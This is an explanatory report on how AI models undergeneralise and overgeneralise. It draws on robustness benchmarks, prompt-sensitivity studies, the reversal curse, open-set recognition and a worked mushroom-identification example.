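# Undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation in AI models, and human generalisation as the standard

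## What generalisation is and how it can fail in two directions

Generalisation is using what one has learnt from some cases to respond to new ones. A child who has seen a few dozen dogs will call the next one a dog too, even if she has never seen the breed. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in a review for psychologists, define the word in much the same way, and they start from the fact that nobody sees the same object in the same circumstances twice. Even recognising one's own cup in evening light therefore takes some generalising.

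Most current AI models learn their behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, so their usefulness depends largely on how well they generalise. Engineers assemble training cases, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. A good fit is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model that had only stored every photograph with its label would score perfectly on the training cases but be unable to label a new photograph. Engineers therefore test the model on cases they kept out of training.

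The choice of test cases makes a large difference. Developers usually shuffle all the data and split them at random. The test cases are then new, but they are of the same kind as the training cases, from the same sources and in about the same proportions. Real use seldom matches the training data this closely. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) built *FungiTastic*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), from twenty years of Danish fungus records. They point out that developers collect training data well before anyone uses the model, and that the world changes in the meantime. They therefore split the records by date, so that models train on everything up to the end of 2021 and the final test uses records from 2023. In one subset, the training years contain 215 species and the test year 193, in different proportions. In the full collection, some species appear only in the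 later years.

A systematic difference like this between the training data and the data met in use is a **distribution shift**. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats the data as coming from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras, where each domain d has its own distribution of cases, P(d). The training data are then a mixture, Σ q(d)·P(d), where q(d) is the share of domain d, and the data met in use are the same sum with different shares. If a hospital's share was zero in training, the model has seen no cases from it, and if the share was small, the model may have seen too few to do well there.

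The effect can be large. Koh and colleagues tested a model that looked for tumours in images of tissue. It was right 93.2% of the time on new images from its training hospitals and 70.3% of the time on images from a different hospital. The shift may not explain the whole gap, because the other hospital's images might be harder for any model, a problem Koh and colleagues raise about comparisons of this type. A better comparison keeps the test images the same and varies only the training. They did this for the task of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A model whose training included some fields from the test regions scored 63.3% and a model trained without them scored 49.6% on the same photographs, so the difficulty of the photographs is unlikely to explain the drop.

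Newer models have the same problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers large pre-trained models that make predictions from tables of data. All of them did worse after a shift, though how much worse varied a good deal with the dataset. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports on programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. The researchers trained a detector on nine subject areas and tested it on a tenth, and did this ten times. Each time, the detector scored well below its score on familiar material. Training on more sources narrowed the gap but did not close it.

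A distribution shift is a change in the data, and it doesn't always lead to errors. Koh and colleagues left several shifts out of their benchmark because those shifts barely reduced models' accuracy. When accuracy does fall, the average score doesn't distinguish between two opposite failures. A tumour detector at a new hospital may change its answer because of a quirk in the images that is unrelated to tumours. Or it may give the same answer for healthy tissue and a tumour because it never learnt to use the difference between them.

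### Two errors and a reference

*Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) is a recent attempt to name the two failures. It is a perspective paper by 25 researchers from AI and cognitive science, and it reports no new experiments. It was motivated partly by confusion over the word "generalisation", which co-author Benjamin Paaßen says "means completely different things for AI and humans" in a university announcement (Nienhaus, *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*). The paper distinguishes between forming a general idea, the idea that results, and applying that idea to a new case, and it treats both failures as errors in applying the idea.

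Ilievski and colleagues say that undergeneralisation occurs when a change in the input, whether or not a person could perceive it, "causes a considerable modification within a model". Their examples are image classifiers that get worse when the camera or the surroundings change, and language models whose performance depends on the wording of the request. Models overgeneralise, on their account, when they ignore critical differences and so make false predictions with too much confidence. Examples include hallucination, in which a language model makes a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported by its source, and the prediction of a person's traits from the statistics of a demographic group. They add that people assess models against human abilities to generalise because models are built to be of value to people.

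The definition of undergeneralisation leaves out whether the change *ought* to matter. When a photograph of a cat is replaced with one of a dog, a good classifier's output changes considerably, as it should. Read literally, the definition counts that as undergeneralisation, while a useless model that gives one answer for everything would never undergeneralise. This is clearly not the intended meaning. All the examples involve changes that should have left the answer alone, and the account of overgeneralisation does contain the missing element, in the words "false" and "critical". Vered Shwartz, another of the 25, had covered both cases at the seminar. In her abstract in the seminar's report, Hammer, Ilievski and colleagues' *Generalization by People and Machines*, she asks for predictions that stay the same when the input changes superficially and change when its meaning does. Applying this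 requires some way to decide which changes are superficial.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) has a notation that makes this explicit. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. In it, f is the model and O is an "oracle" that gives every input its true label. Because "oracle" suggests infallibility, this report calls O **the reference**, meaning whatever fixes the right answer for an input. It may be a person, an expert, a measurement or a written specification. Let x be an input on which the model is right, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x′ be a changed version of x.

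- **Undergeneralisation:** O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer changes although the reference's answer does not.
- **Overgeneralisation:** O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The model's answer stays the same although the reference's answer changes.

In both cases the model is wrong on x′. When it undergeneralises, the right answer stays the same, with f(x) = O(x) = O(x′), but the model's answer changes, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). When it overgeneralises, f(x′) still equals O(x), which is no longer the right answer. The model must be right on x because otherwise a model that was wrong on x and right on x′ would count as undergeneralising, even though it had corrected a mistake.

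Tramèr and colleagues also require x′ to lie within a fixed distance of x, measured on the pixels, which the definitions above do not. Without a limit on the change, the same mistake can count as either kind of failure. If a model misreads a "3" as an "8", the mistake is overgeneralisation when that "3" is paired with an "8" the model reads correctly, and undergeneralisation when it is paired with a "3" the model reads correctly. Both terms therefore describe a pair of inputs rather than a single mistake, and they are informative only when someone can say how x′ differs from x. One can do this by giving the pixel distance or by naming the change, such as different weather or a different species. Naming the change also works for text and for other cases where pixel distance isn't relevant.

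Some mistakes fit neither definition. If the right answer changes from "cat" to "dog" and the model's answer changes from "cat" to "fox", the model has responded to a real difference, but its new answer is wrong.

Inputs that belong to no class are a harder case. The oracle in Tramèr and colleagues' set-up can return a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could sensibly label, but their definition of the second error excludes such inputs, and their model has no way to give that answer. These inputs are common outside the laboratory, so it also counts as overgeneralisation when the reference's answer is "none of these" but the model names a class, whether or not it gave the same class for x. The model has then applied something it learnt to an input that lies outside everything it learnt.

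Confidence is better kept separate from the direction of an error, although Ilievski and colleagues include it in their definition. A model that wrongly gives x′ the old answer makes an error in the same direction whether its confidence is 55% or 99%. Its confidence affects whether anyone is warned about the error. This is a matter of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Overgeneralisation often comes with high confidence, but whether it does in a given case has to be measured.

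### The mushroom app

Suppose an app looks at photographs of wild mushrooms and answers "edible" or "poisonous". Given x, a photograph of an edible mushroom taken on a dry day, it correctly answers "edible".

| Photograph | Reference, O | App, f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible mushroom, dry day (x) | edible | edible | correct |
| The same mushroom in the rain | edible | poisonous | undergeneralisation |
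| A poisonous lookalike | poisonous | edible | overgeneralisation |
| A painted wooden mushroom | none of these | edible | overgeneralisation |

Rain changes the colours and shine in the photograph but not the mushroom's chemistry. Replacing the mushroom with a lookalike may change the photograph far less than rain does, but this is the change that matters because the lookalike's chemistry is different.

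The harm an error does depends on which wrong answer the model gives, not on whether it overgeneralised or undergeneralised. Picek and colleagues note that taking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the reverse mistake means, at worst, going home without mushrooms. In the table, overgeneralisation leads to the more dangerous mistake. But undergeneralisation can lead to it too, for example if an app correctly identifies a mushroom as poisonous but changes its answer to "edible" because of rain.

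Whether a model has generalised correctly also depends on its task. Suppose the app confuses two species that are both safe to eat. It has overgeneralised if its task is to name the species, but it has made no mistake if its task is only to classify them as edible or poisonous.

The app is invented, but its faults are realistic. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* tested three real apps on pictures of 78 specimens from Victoria, Australia, after an observed increase in poisonings in which an app had identified a poisonous species as edible. That error is the same as, or close to, the one in the lookalike row of the table. A newspaper article from August 2026, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, describes a newer study of 12 tools in which even the best failed almost one time in seven. Accuracy fell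 sharply in poor light or when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, which is consistent with undergeneralisation. The tools also compute a ranked list of probabilities but display only one name, so users can't see how uncertain the identification is. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review from 2026, rates the accuracy of such apps as still too low for safe use and warns of false reassurance.

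### Who or what plays O

Researchers do not all use "overgeneralisation" in the sense defined above. Linguists apply it to children's word errors, and *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) extends that usage to language models that accept a verb in a construction where speakers avoid it. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025), overgeneralising means applying a learnt rule to its exceptions. The researchers take data that follow a rule, replace some of the labels with wrong ones, and train a model on the result. The model overgeneralises if it does as well on the altered items as on the rest when scored against the original labels. When the model answers an exception by the rule, that answer is an error if O is the altered labels but correct if O is the original labels.

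The table in the mushroom example stipulated O, but someone testing a real app has to choose it. Tramèr and colleagues, who complain that dependence on an oracle makes such definitions hard to work with, accepted a label when more than 70% of a group of people agreed on it. The comparison of three mushroom apps relied on an expert mycologist. Picek and colleagues have expert species labels for their whole collection and DNA-based labels for a separate test set of 2,041 records. They present the DNA-based labels as far more reliable than benchmark labels usually are. Ilievski and colleagues would measure models against people.

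These candidates often agree, and then it doesn't matter which one we choose. But suppose a poisonous species looks so much like an edible one that a panel of experts, judging only from the photograph, calls it edible, and so does the app. A DNA test shows that it is the poisonous species. The app has generalised correctly if O is the panel, but if O is the DNA test, both the app and the panel have overgeneralised.

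## Undergeneralisation: when a harmless change alters the answer

The mushroom app of the previous section changed its answer because of rain, which its developers would not have wanted. This could have happened because they took all their training photographs on dry days, and glossy caps happened to be more common among the poisonous species they photographed. A rule that counted gloss towards "poisonous" would have classified more of the training photographs correctly, so training would have strengthened it. Since rain makes every cap glossy, the app would then have mistaken an edible mushroom for a poisonous one.

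Training permits this because of the quantity it minimises. In the usual set-up, an algorithm looks for the model f with the lowest average error on the training cases:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ is its label, n is the number of photographs and L is a penalty for a wrong answer. Training favours any feature that lowers this average, even one that has nothing to do with mushrooms. If no training photograph shows a wet mushroom, the app's answers on wet mushrooms don't affect the average. Two models that give the same answers on every dry photograph then have the same training error, even if they disagree on every wet one. Which one the developers get depends on the model's design and the training procedure, which nobody chose with wet mushrooms in mind. Ilievski and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of learning from data, because one can expect such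 a model to generalise only in areas that its observations cover.

The obvious remedy is to add wet photographs with the right labels, or to make some by editing the dry ones. A model that reacts to rain then gets a worse average score. But this only deals with the changes somebody thought of, and fog or a new phone camera may cause the same trouble.

### Blur, weather and camera noise

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made this problem measurable for images. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of objects and animals, and damaged copies of them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, each at five strengths. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, keeps the original labels, on the assumption that a damaged picture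 of a dog should still be labelled a dog. This assumption fails if the damage is so strong that nobody could tell what the picture shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the same kinds of damage, because they wanted to test how models cope with unfamiliar damage.

Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so they scored each model against a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) writes out the calculation. If E(c,s) is a model's error rate under corruption c at strength s, its corruption error is

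CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

This score partly reflects accuracy on clean images, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on those will usually make fewer on damaged ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which counts only the errors that the damage adds. For example, AlexNet gets 43.5% of the clean images wrong. Suppose it gets 80% wrong under some blur, while a newer model gets 24% wrong on clean images and 64% wrong under the same blur. The newer model's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, an apparent improvement. But the blur added 40 points to the newer model's error rate and only 36.5 to AlexNet's, so the newer model's relative score is 40/36.5, or about 110%. Real models followed this pattern.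 An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" between AlexNet and ResNet, a much more accurate network from 2015. The 2019 version suggests that it had declined.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. Its developers trained a simple classifier on top of the model using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested it on several harder collections. DINOv3 had an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, against 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2, and was the best of the models they compared. Accuracy on clean images no longer predicts these scores well. SigLIP 2, a model trained on images with text, was right on 89.1% of clean images, against 87.3% for DINOv2, but had a worse ImageNet-C score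 of 30.0. In 2018, models with similar clean error rates had fairly similar corruption errors.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Liu and colleagues applied nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness, to the inputs of six large models from OpenAI and Meta, and found that the models were generally not robust. They mainly measured changes in the embedding, the list of numbers that a model computes for an image and that other programs then use. An embedding can change without changing any answer, which would not be undergeneralisation in the sense of f(x′) ≠ f(x). But they also found that the edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings, and that their robustness scores predicted the size of the drop. Training the finished models further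 made the embeddings more stable without making them less useful.

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, do fairly well on many kinds of image damage. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) attributes this to the training data, which presumably contain plenty of damaged pictures. Its experiments therefore concentrate on noise, blur and snow, which affect these models more. The explanation fits the account of training above. If it is right, a good score today may show only that the training data covered the damage, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test models on unfamiliar damage. Nobody can keep JPEG artefacts, for example, out of training data gathered from the web.

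The scoring method also makes robustness difficult to judge when the questions are hard. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) divides each model's errors by those of the model with the lowest accuracy on undamaged pictures. On MMBench, a fairly easy set of picture questions, Qwen3-VL-30B made 56% to 71% as many errors as that baseline, depending on the kind of damage. On the harder MMMU-Pro, every model scored between 85% and 102%. The baseline gets 68.8% of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong before any damage, so the scores include many errors that damage didn't cause. Similar scores therefore don't show that the models are about equally robust. If damage had no effect on any model, one that got 60% of the questions wrong would still score 60/68.8, or 87%, because of its errors on undamaged pictures.

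Comparing average accuracy can hide undergeneralisation altogether. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 kinds of damage and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy. For example, if 50 answers in a thousand go from wrong to right and 40 go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point, although the model has undergeneralised 40 times. The results show that one has to compare answers picture by picture, but not how common such changes are in ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues picked questions on which damage tends to change the models' answers.

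### Wording, layout and numbers

With text, a harmless change is usually one that keeps the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on prompts that differed only in layout: capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label such as "Answer" and what follows it. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts. Models were still sensitive to layout when they were larger or were given more worked examples.

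The likely reason is the same as for images. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, and the layout of that text helps it predict. For example, an exam paper and a careless forum post tend to continue differently even when they ask the same question. Training therefore rewards the model for using layout, and nothing in training teaches it to ignore layout when someone wants a correct answer.

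Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. Many tests look for an exact string, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. A model that writes a full sentence when the test requires a single letter is marked wrong, even if it picked the right option. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and the differences between templates shrank substantially when another language model judged whether each answer meant the right thing. In the notation used here, many apparent cases of f(x′) ≠ f(x) were the same answer in different words.

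Other measurements from 2025 still show some sensitivity to harmless changes. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, found that paraphrasing the prompt changed accuracy by up to 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Reordering the answer options changed it by up to 6.1% on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human examinations. They object to reporting only one score per test, often the best one from a carefully chosen set-up.

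*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba et al., 2025) proposes treating a model's score as a quantity that varies across all the rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning, and estimating its average and spread from a sample of them. The method also estimates how many rewordings a trustworthy result needs. If scores vary between rewordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over n independently chosen rewordings has a standard error of 4/√n points, so it takes 16 rewordings to reduce that error to one point. A test that uses a single wording can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. Lior and colleagues found substantial sensitivity to wording even in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest models.

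Another kind of test changes the problem itself. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied between sets of versions and were worse on average when the numbers changed, although GPT-4o, the strongest model tested this way, lost very little. This only partly fits the definition of undergeneralisation, because new numbers change the right answer while the method of solution stays the same, and some numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

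A second experiment in the same work avoids this problem by adding a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, somebody picks kiwis on three days, and the problem mentions that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The remark doesn't change the total, but several models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Here O(x′) = O(x) holds exactly, so these are clear cases of undergeneralisation.

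### Facts learnt in one direction

Reversing a fact is another way to reword it. Anyone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also knows that he is her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often fail to make this inference. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

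That comparison has a weakness, because the web contains far more text about celebrities than about their parents. The researchers also invented people and facts, so that they controlled everything the models had read about them. They fine-tuned models on statements in one order, such as a name followed by a description, and then tested them in the reverse order. The models did well in the trained order, but in the reverse order they got almost nothing right and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

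"Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" have different right answers. But the same fact can be put as two yes-or-no questions, "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", and the reference answer to both is "yes". A model that has learnt the fact in only one direction is liable to get only one of them right.

This failure too comes from something the training error doesn't measure. When a model learns to predict the words of "A is B" from left to right, training adjusts what it produces after A, but no part of the error depends on what it would produce after B. A person who reads the sentence presumably remembers a relation between A and B, whereas the model is trained only to continue the text.

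Berglund and colleagues noted that models can easily infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared giving models information in the prompt with fine-tuning them on it. Models generally drew more kinds of inference from facts in the prompt, though fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. When the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, generalisation improved.

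Changing the training also helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This made the models much better at reversals. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text instead of predicting words from left to right. It beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a famous poem, though GPT-4o was much better at supplying the next line. So the reversal curse seems to come from the direction of training, not from neural networks as such.

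However, a model that reversed every sentence of the form "A is B" would overgeneralise instead of undergeneralising. For example, "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog.

### Random slips and systematic errors

The experiments so far compare a model's answers before and after a change. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so their answers to the same question can differ from one try to the next. A test of consistency has to separate this randomness from the effect of the change.

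*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four members of a family.

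The drop from about 97% to about 86% could occur even if the variations had no effect. A model that got a random 3% of its answers wrong, regardless of the variation, would get five in a row right with probability 0.97⁵, which is about 86%.

According to Faisal, the exam requires 16 correct answers per family rather than five, because a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four tries. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The five leading models range from 96% to 98% accuracy, which would predict pass rates of 52% to 72%. Yet even the lowest of the five, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5%. The best models are therefore *more* consistent than this predicts, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families.

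The mistakes are concentrated in a small share of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of the families. Its error rate of 2.2% means an average of 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 mistakes per family. Since all of these fall in the 7.6% of families that it fails, a failed family contains on average about 0.35/0.076 ≈ 4.6 wrong answers out of 16. If the mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 1.2.

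Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates add up. If a model is 97% accurate at each step and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a 23-step task is just under half. If its errors were concentrated in a few weak areas, it would do much better than that on most tasks and much worse on the few that repeatedly involve those areas.

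Even concentrated errors do not prove undergeneralisation. A model may find a whole family hard and make mistakes on all four questions at a similar rate. Or it may answer three of the questions correctly every time and fail the fourth because of what the variation changed. Both can produce the same average, so telling them apart requires the number of right answers to each question. Suppose a model gets four of the 16 answers wrong. If the four questions are equally hard for it, the chance that all four mistakes fall on the same question is 4 in 1,820, or about 0.2%. Four mistakes on one question would therefore be strong evidence that the model responds to something in that question, while one mistake on each would suggest that the variations make no difference.

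A model's success rate might also change for a legitimate reason. Counting eleven mugs is harder than counting four, and the right answer is different. The cleanest data would come from pairs of questions that have the same right answer and that people find equally easy, with many tries at each. A model undergeneralises on such a pair if its success rates on the two questions differ by more than the variation across repeated tries at one question would explain. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar take a similar approach. According to PromptLayer's *How Stable Are LLMs?* (2024), their method compares the distribution of a model's answers before and after a change to the prompt, instead of comparing single answers. The answer key needs checking as well. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports label errors throughout common benchmarks, and a wrong key marks correct answers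 as failures every time, which can look like a systematic weakness.

Maths problems provide direct evidence of systematic failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the details of school maths problems over a wide range of values. The three models they name, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are small or inexpensive. On some problems, a small share of the versions accounted for most of the failures. This pattern was strong enough that the researchers could estimate a model's failure rate with up to 156 times fewer answers by testing mainly the versions on which it was prone to fail, rather than versions at random. A model that fails on certain versions of a problem and solves the rest is responding to details that do not change the method of solution. Such selective failure is much closer to undergeneralisation than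 a low consistency score is.

The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* seem to have a different source. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. That would make sense if the models often misread the picture, because they would then reason from the wrong facts. These results suggest that many of the failed families are hard as a whole, though only the counts for each question could show whether they are.

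The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam's error rates don't carry over to easy questions in general. The filter also lets in some questions that a model got wrong only by chance. If all five models had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The five models date from before the summer of 2026, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the six months to November. We should expect some apparent progress on questions that entered the exam through a chance mistake, even if the models haven't improved.

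The claim that the questions are easy for people also needs qualifying. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to get each seed question right, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That is lower than the best models' 96% to 98%, although the models' figures also cover the variations. If people's mistakes were independent, they would pass only about 21% of the families (0.908¹⁶). Their real figure might be much higher, since their mistakes probably cluster too, but comparing it with the models' 85.8% would require people to answer whole families repeatedly under the same rules.

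## Overgeneralisation: when a difference that matters is ignored

The mushroom app also called a poisonous lookalike edible. As with rain, the cause could be a gap in the training photographs. If none of them showed the lookalike, training didn't reward the app for using the small differences in gills or stem that distinguish the two species.

A tester can often catch undergeneralisation by comparing a model's answers before and after a change that shouldn't affect them. Overgeneralisation is harder to notice because the model gives the same answer both times, and someone has to know that the right answer has changed. People who use a mushroom identification app, for example, usually do so because they can't tell the species apart.

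### Answers about unfamiliar things

If a user shows the app a photograph of a bicycle, it will still answer "edible" or "poisonous", because it has no other answers. Most image classifiers work like this. The network computes a score for each class on its list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into confidences that add up to 100%:

confidence in class k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

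An ordinary classifier sets aside none of its total probability for "none of these". The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) describes this geometrically. If every possible input is a point in a space, the classifier divides the whole space among the classes it was trained on, including regions with no training examples.

**Open-set recognition** is the task of classifying inputs when some of them belong to classes missing from the training data. *FungiTastic* poses this problem, since some of its species appear only in the later years. Scheirer, Boult and colleagues were the first to formalise it, according to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021). They call the region far from all training examples "open space", and they measure how much of it a classifier claims for the classes it knows:

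open space risk = (open space assigned to known classes) / (all space assigned to known classes)

"Far" can be defined in different ways. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) sets out one version, in which a point is in open space if it lies more than a distance r from every training example.

Suppose a classifier recognises one species by the width of its cap, and the training examples are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 cm wide. With r = 1 cm, open space is every width below 4 cm or above 11 cm. If we consider widths up to 50 cm, a rule that accepts any cap of at least 5 cm covers 45 cm, of which 39 cm are open space. Its open space risk is 39/45, or 87%. A rule that accepts only caps between 5 and 12 cm has a risk of 1/7, or 14%.

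Both rules accept all six training examples, so we can't use training error to justify preferring the narrower one. Scheirer and colleagues therefore proposed minimising a weighted sum of training error and open space risk. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, encloses a class between two parallel boundaries, much as the narrower rule does. But this limits the class in only one direction, so a rule about width alone would also accept a saucer 8 cm across.

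The app can't rely on declining to answer whenever the classifier's confidence is below, say, 80%, because confidence can be high even for inputs very unlike the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this happens in a very common kind of network when the input is far enough away. These networks combine weighted sums with ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence in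 the leading class approaches 100%.

The effect is easiest to see in a network without bias terms, which are constants added to the weighted sums. Multiplying the input by five then multiplies every score by five. If the scores for three classes are (2, 1, 0), the confidence in the leading class is e²/(e² + e + 1), or 67%. Multiplying the input by five changes the scores to (10, 5, 0) and raises the confidence to over 99%, although the network has no better evidence for its answer. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying the input by a larger factor cancels out the division.

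Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. A network that spread its confidence evenly would have given each class 10%. A network trained on handwritten digits did better on photographs, averaging 49% confidence, but averaged 82% on handwritten letters.

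They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to make them as confident as possible. This barely affected accuracy on the original task. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on photographs of classrooms stayed at about 74%. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence was harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The training would therefore probably help the mushroom app less, since a poisonous lookalike resembles an edible mushroom far more closely than a classroom resembles a frog.

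A more direct remedy is to add the missing answer as an extra class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does this and proves that the extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the training data. This guarantee doesn't help much with lookalikes either, because they aren't far from that data.

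Calling a bicycle edible counts as overgeneralisation, as defined earlier, and a confidence threshold won't catch the error if the model's confidence is high.

### When expectation overrides the picture

A model can also overgeneralise about familiar things when they look unusual. In one example from *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a picture shows that a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most leading models that accept both pictures and text answered 114.

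To test this systematically, they used a language model to list 1,200 common expectations, such as that water flows downwards, and to suggest rare but real scenes that violate them, such as a magic show in which water seems to flow upwards. They collected photographs of these scenes, used AI-generated images where they lacked photographs, and wrote a question with four possible answers for each. The resulting benchmark has 4,500 images.

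Each model answered every question with and without the picture. Its answer without the picture shows what it expects. Ma and colleagues excluded the questions that a model answered correctly without the picture, and counted how often it kept its expected answer after seeing the picture. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time, the lowest rate among 24 models. The rate was 29% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72% for the smallest model.

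These errors fit the definition well. Let x be a picture in which the boy has written 114 and x′ the one in which he has written 110. The right answer changes, but the model's answer stays the same. However, the models were not tested on the ordinary version of each scene, so the answer without a picture has to stand in for f(x). This seems reasonable, since a model that answers 114 without a picture will probably also read a written 114 correctly.

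The pattern of wrong answers supports this interpretation. GPT-5.5 chose the right answer 70% of the time, the expected one 26% of the time, and one of the other two options 4% of the time. If it had misread the pictures and picked a wrong option at random, the expected answer would have made up about a third of its errors, but it made up 87%. Part of the difference may be because the other options were less plausible.

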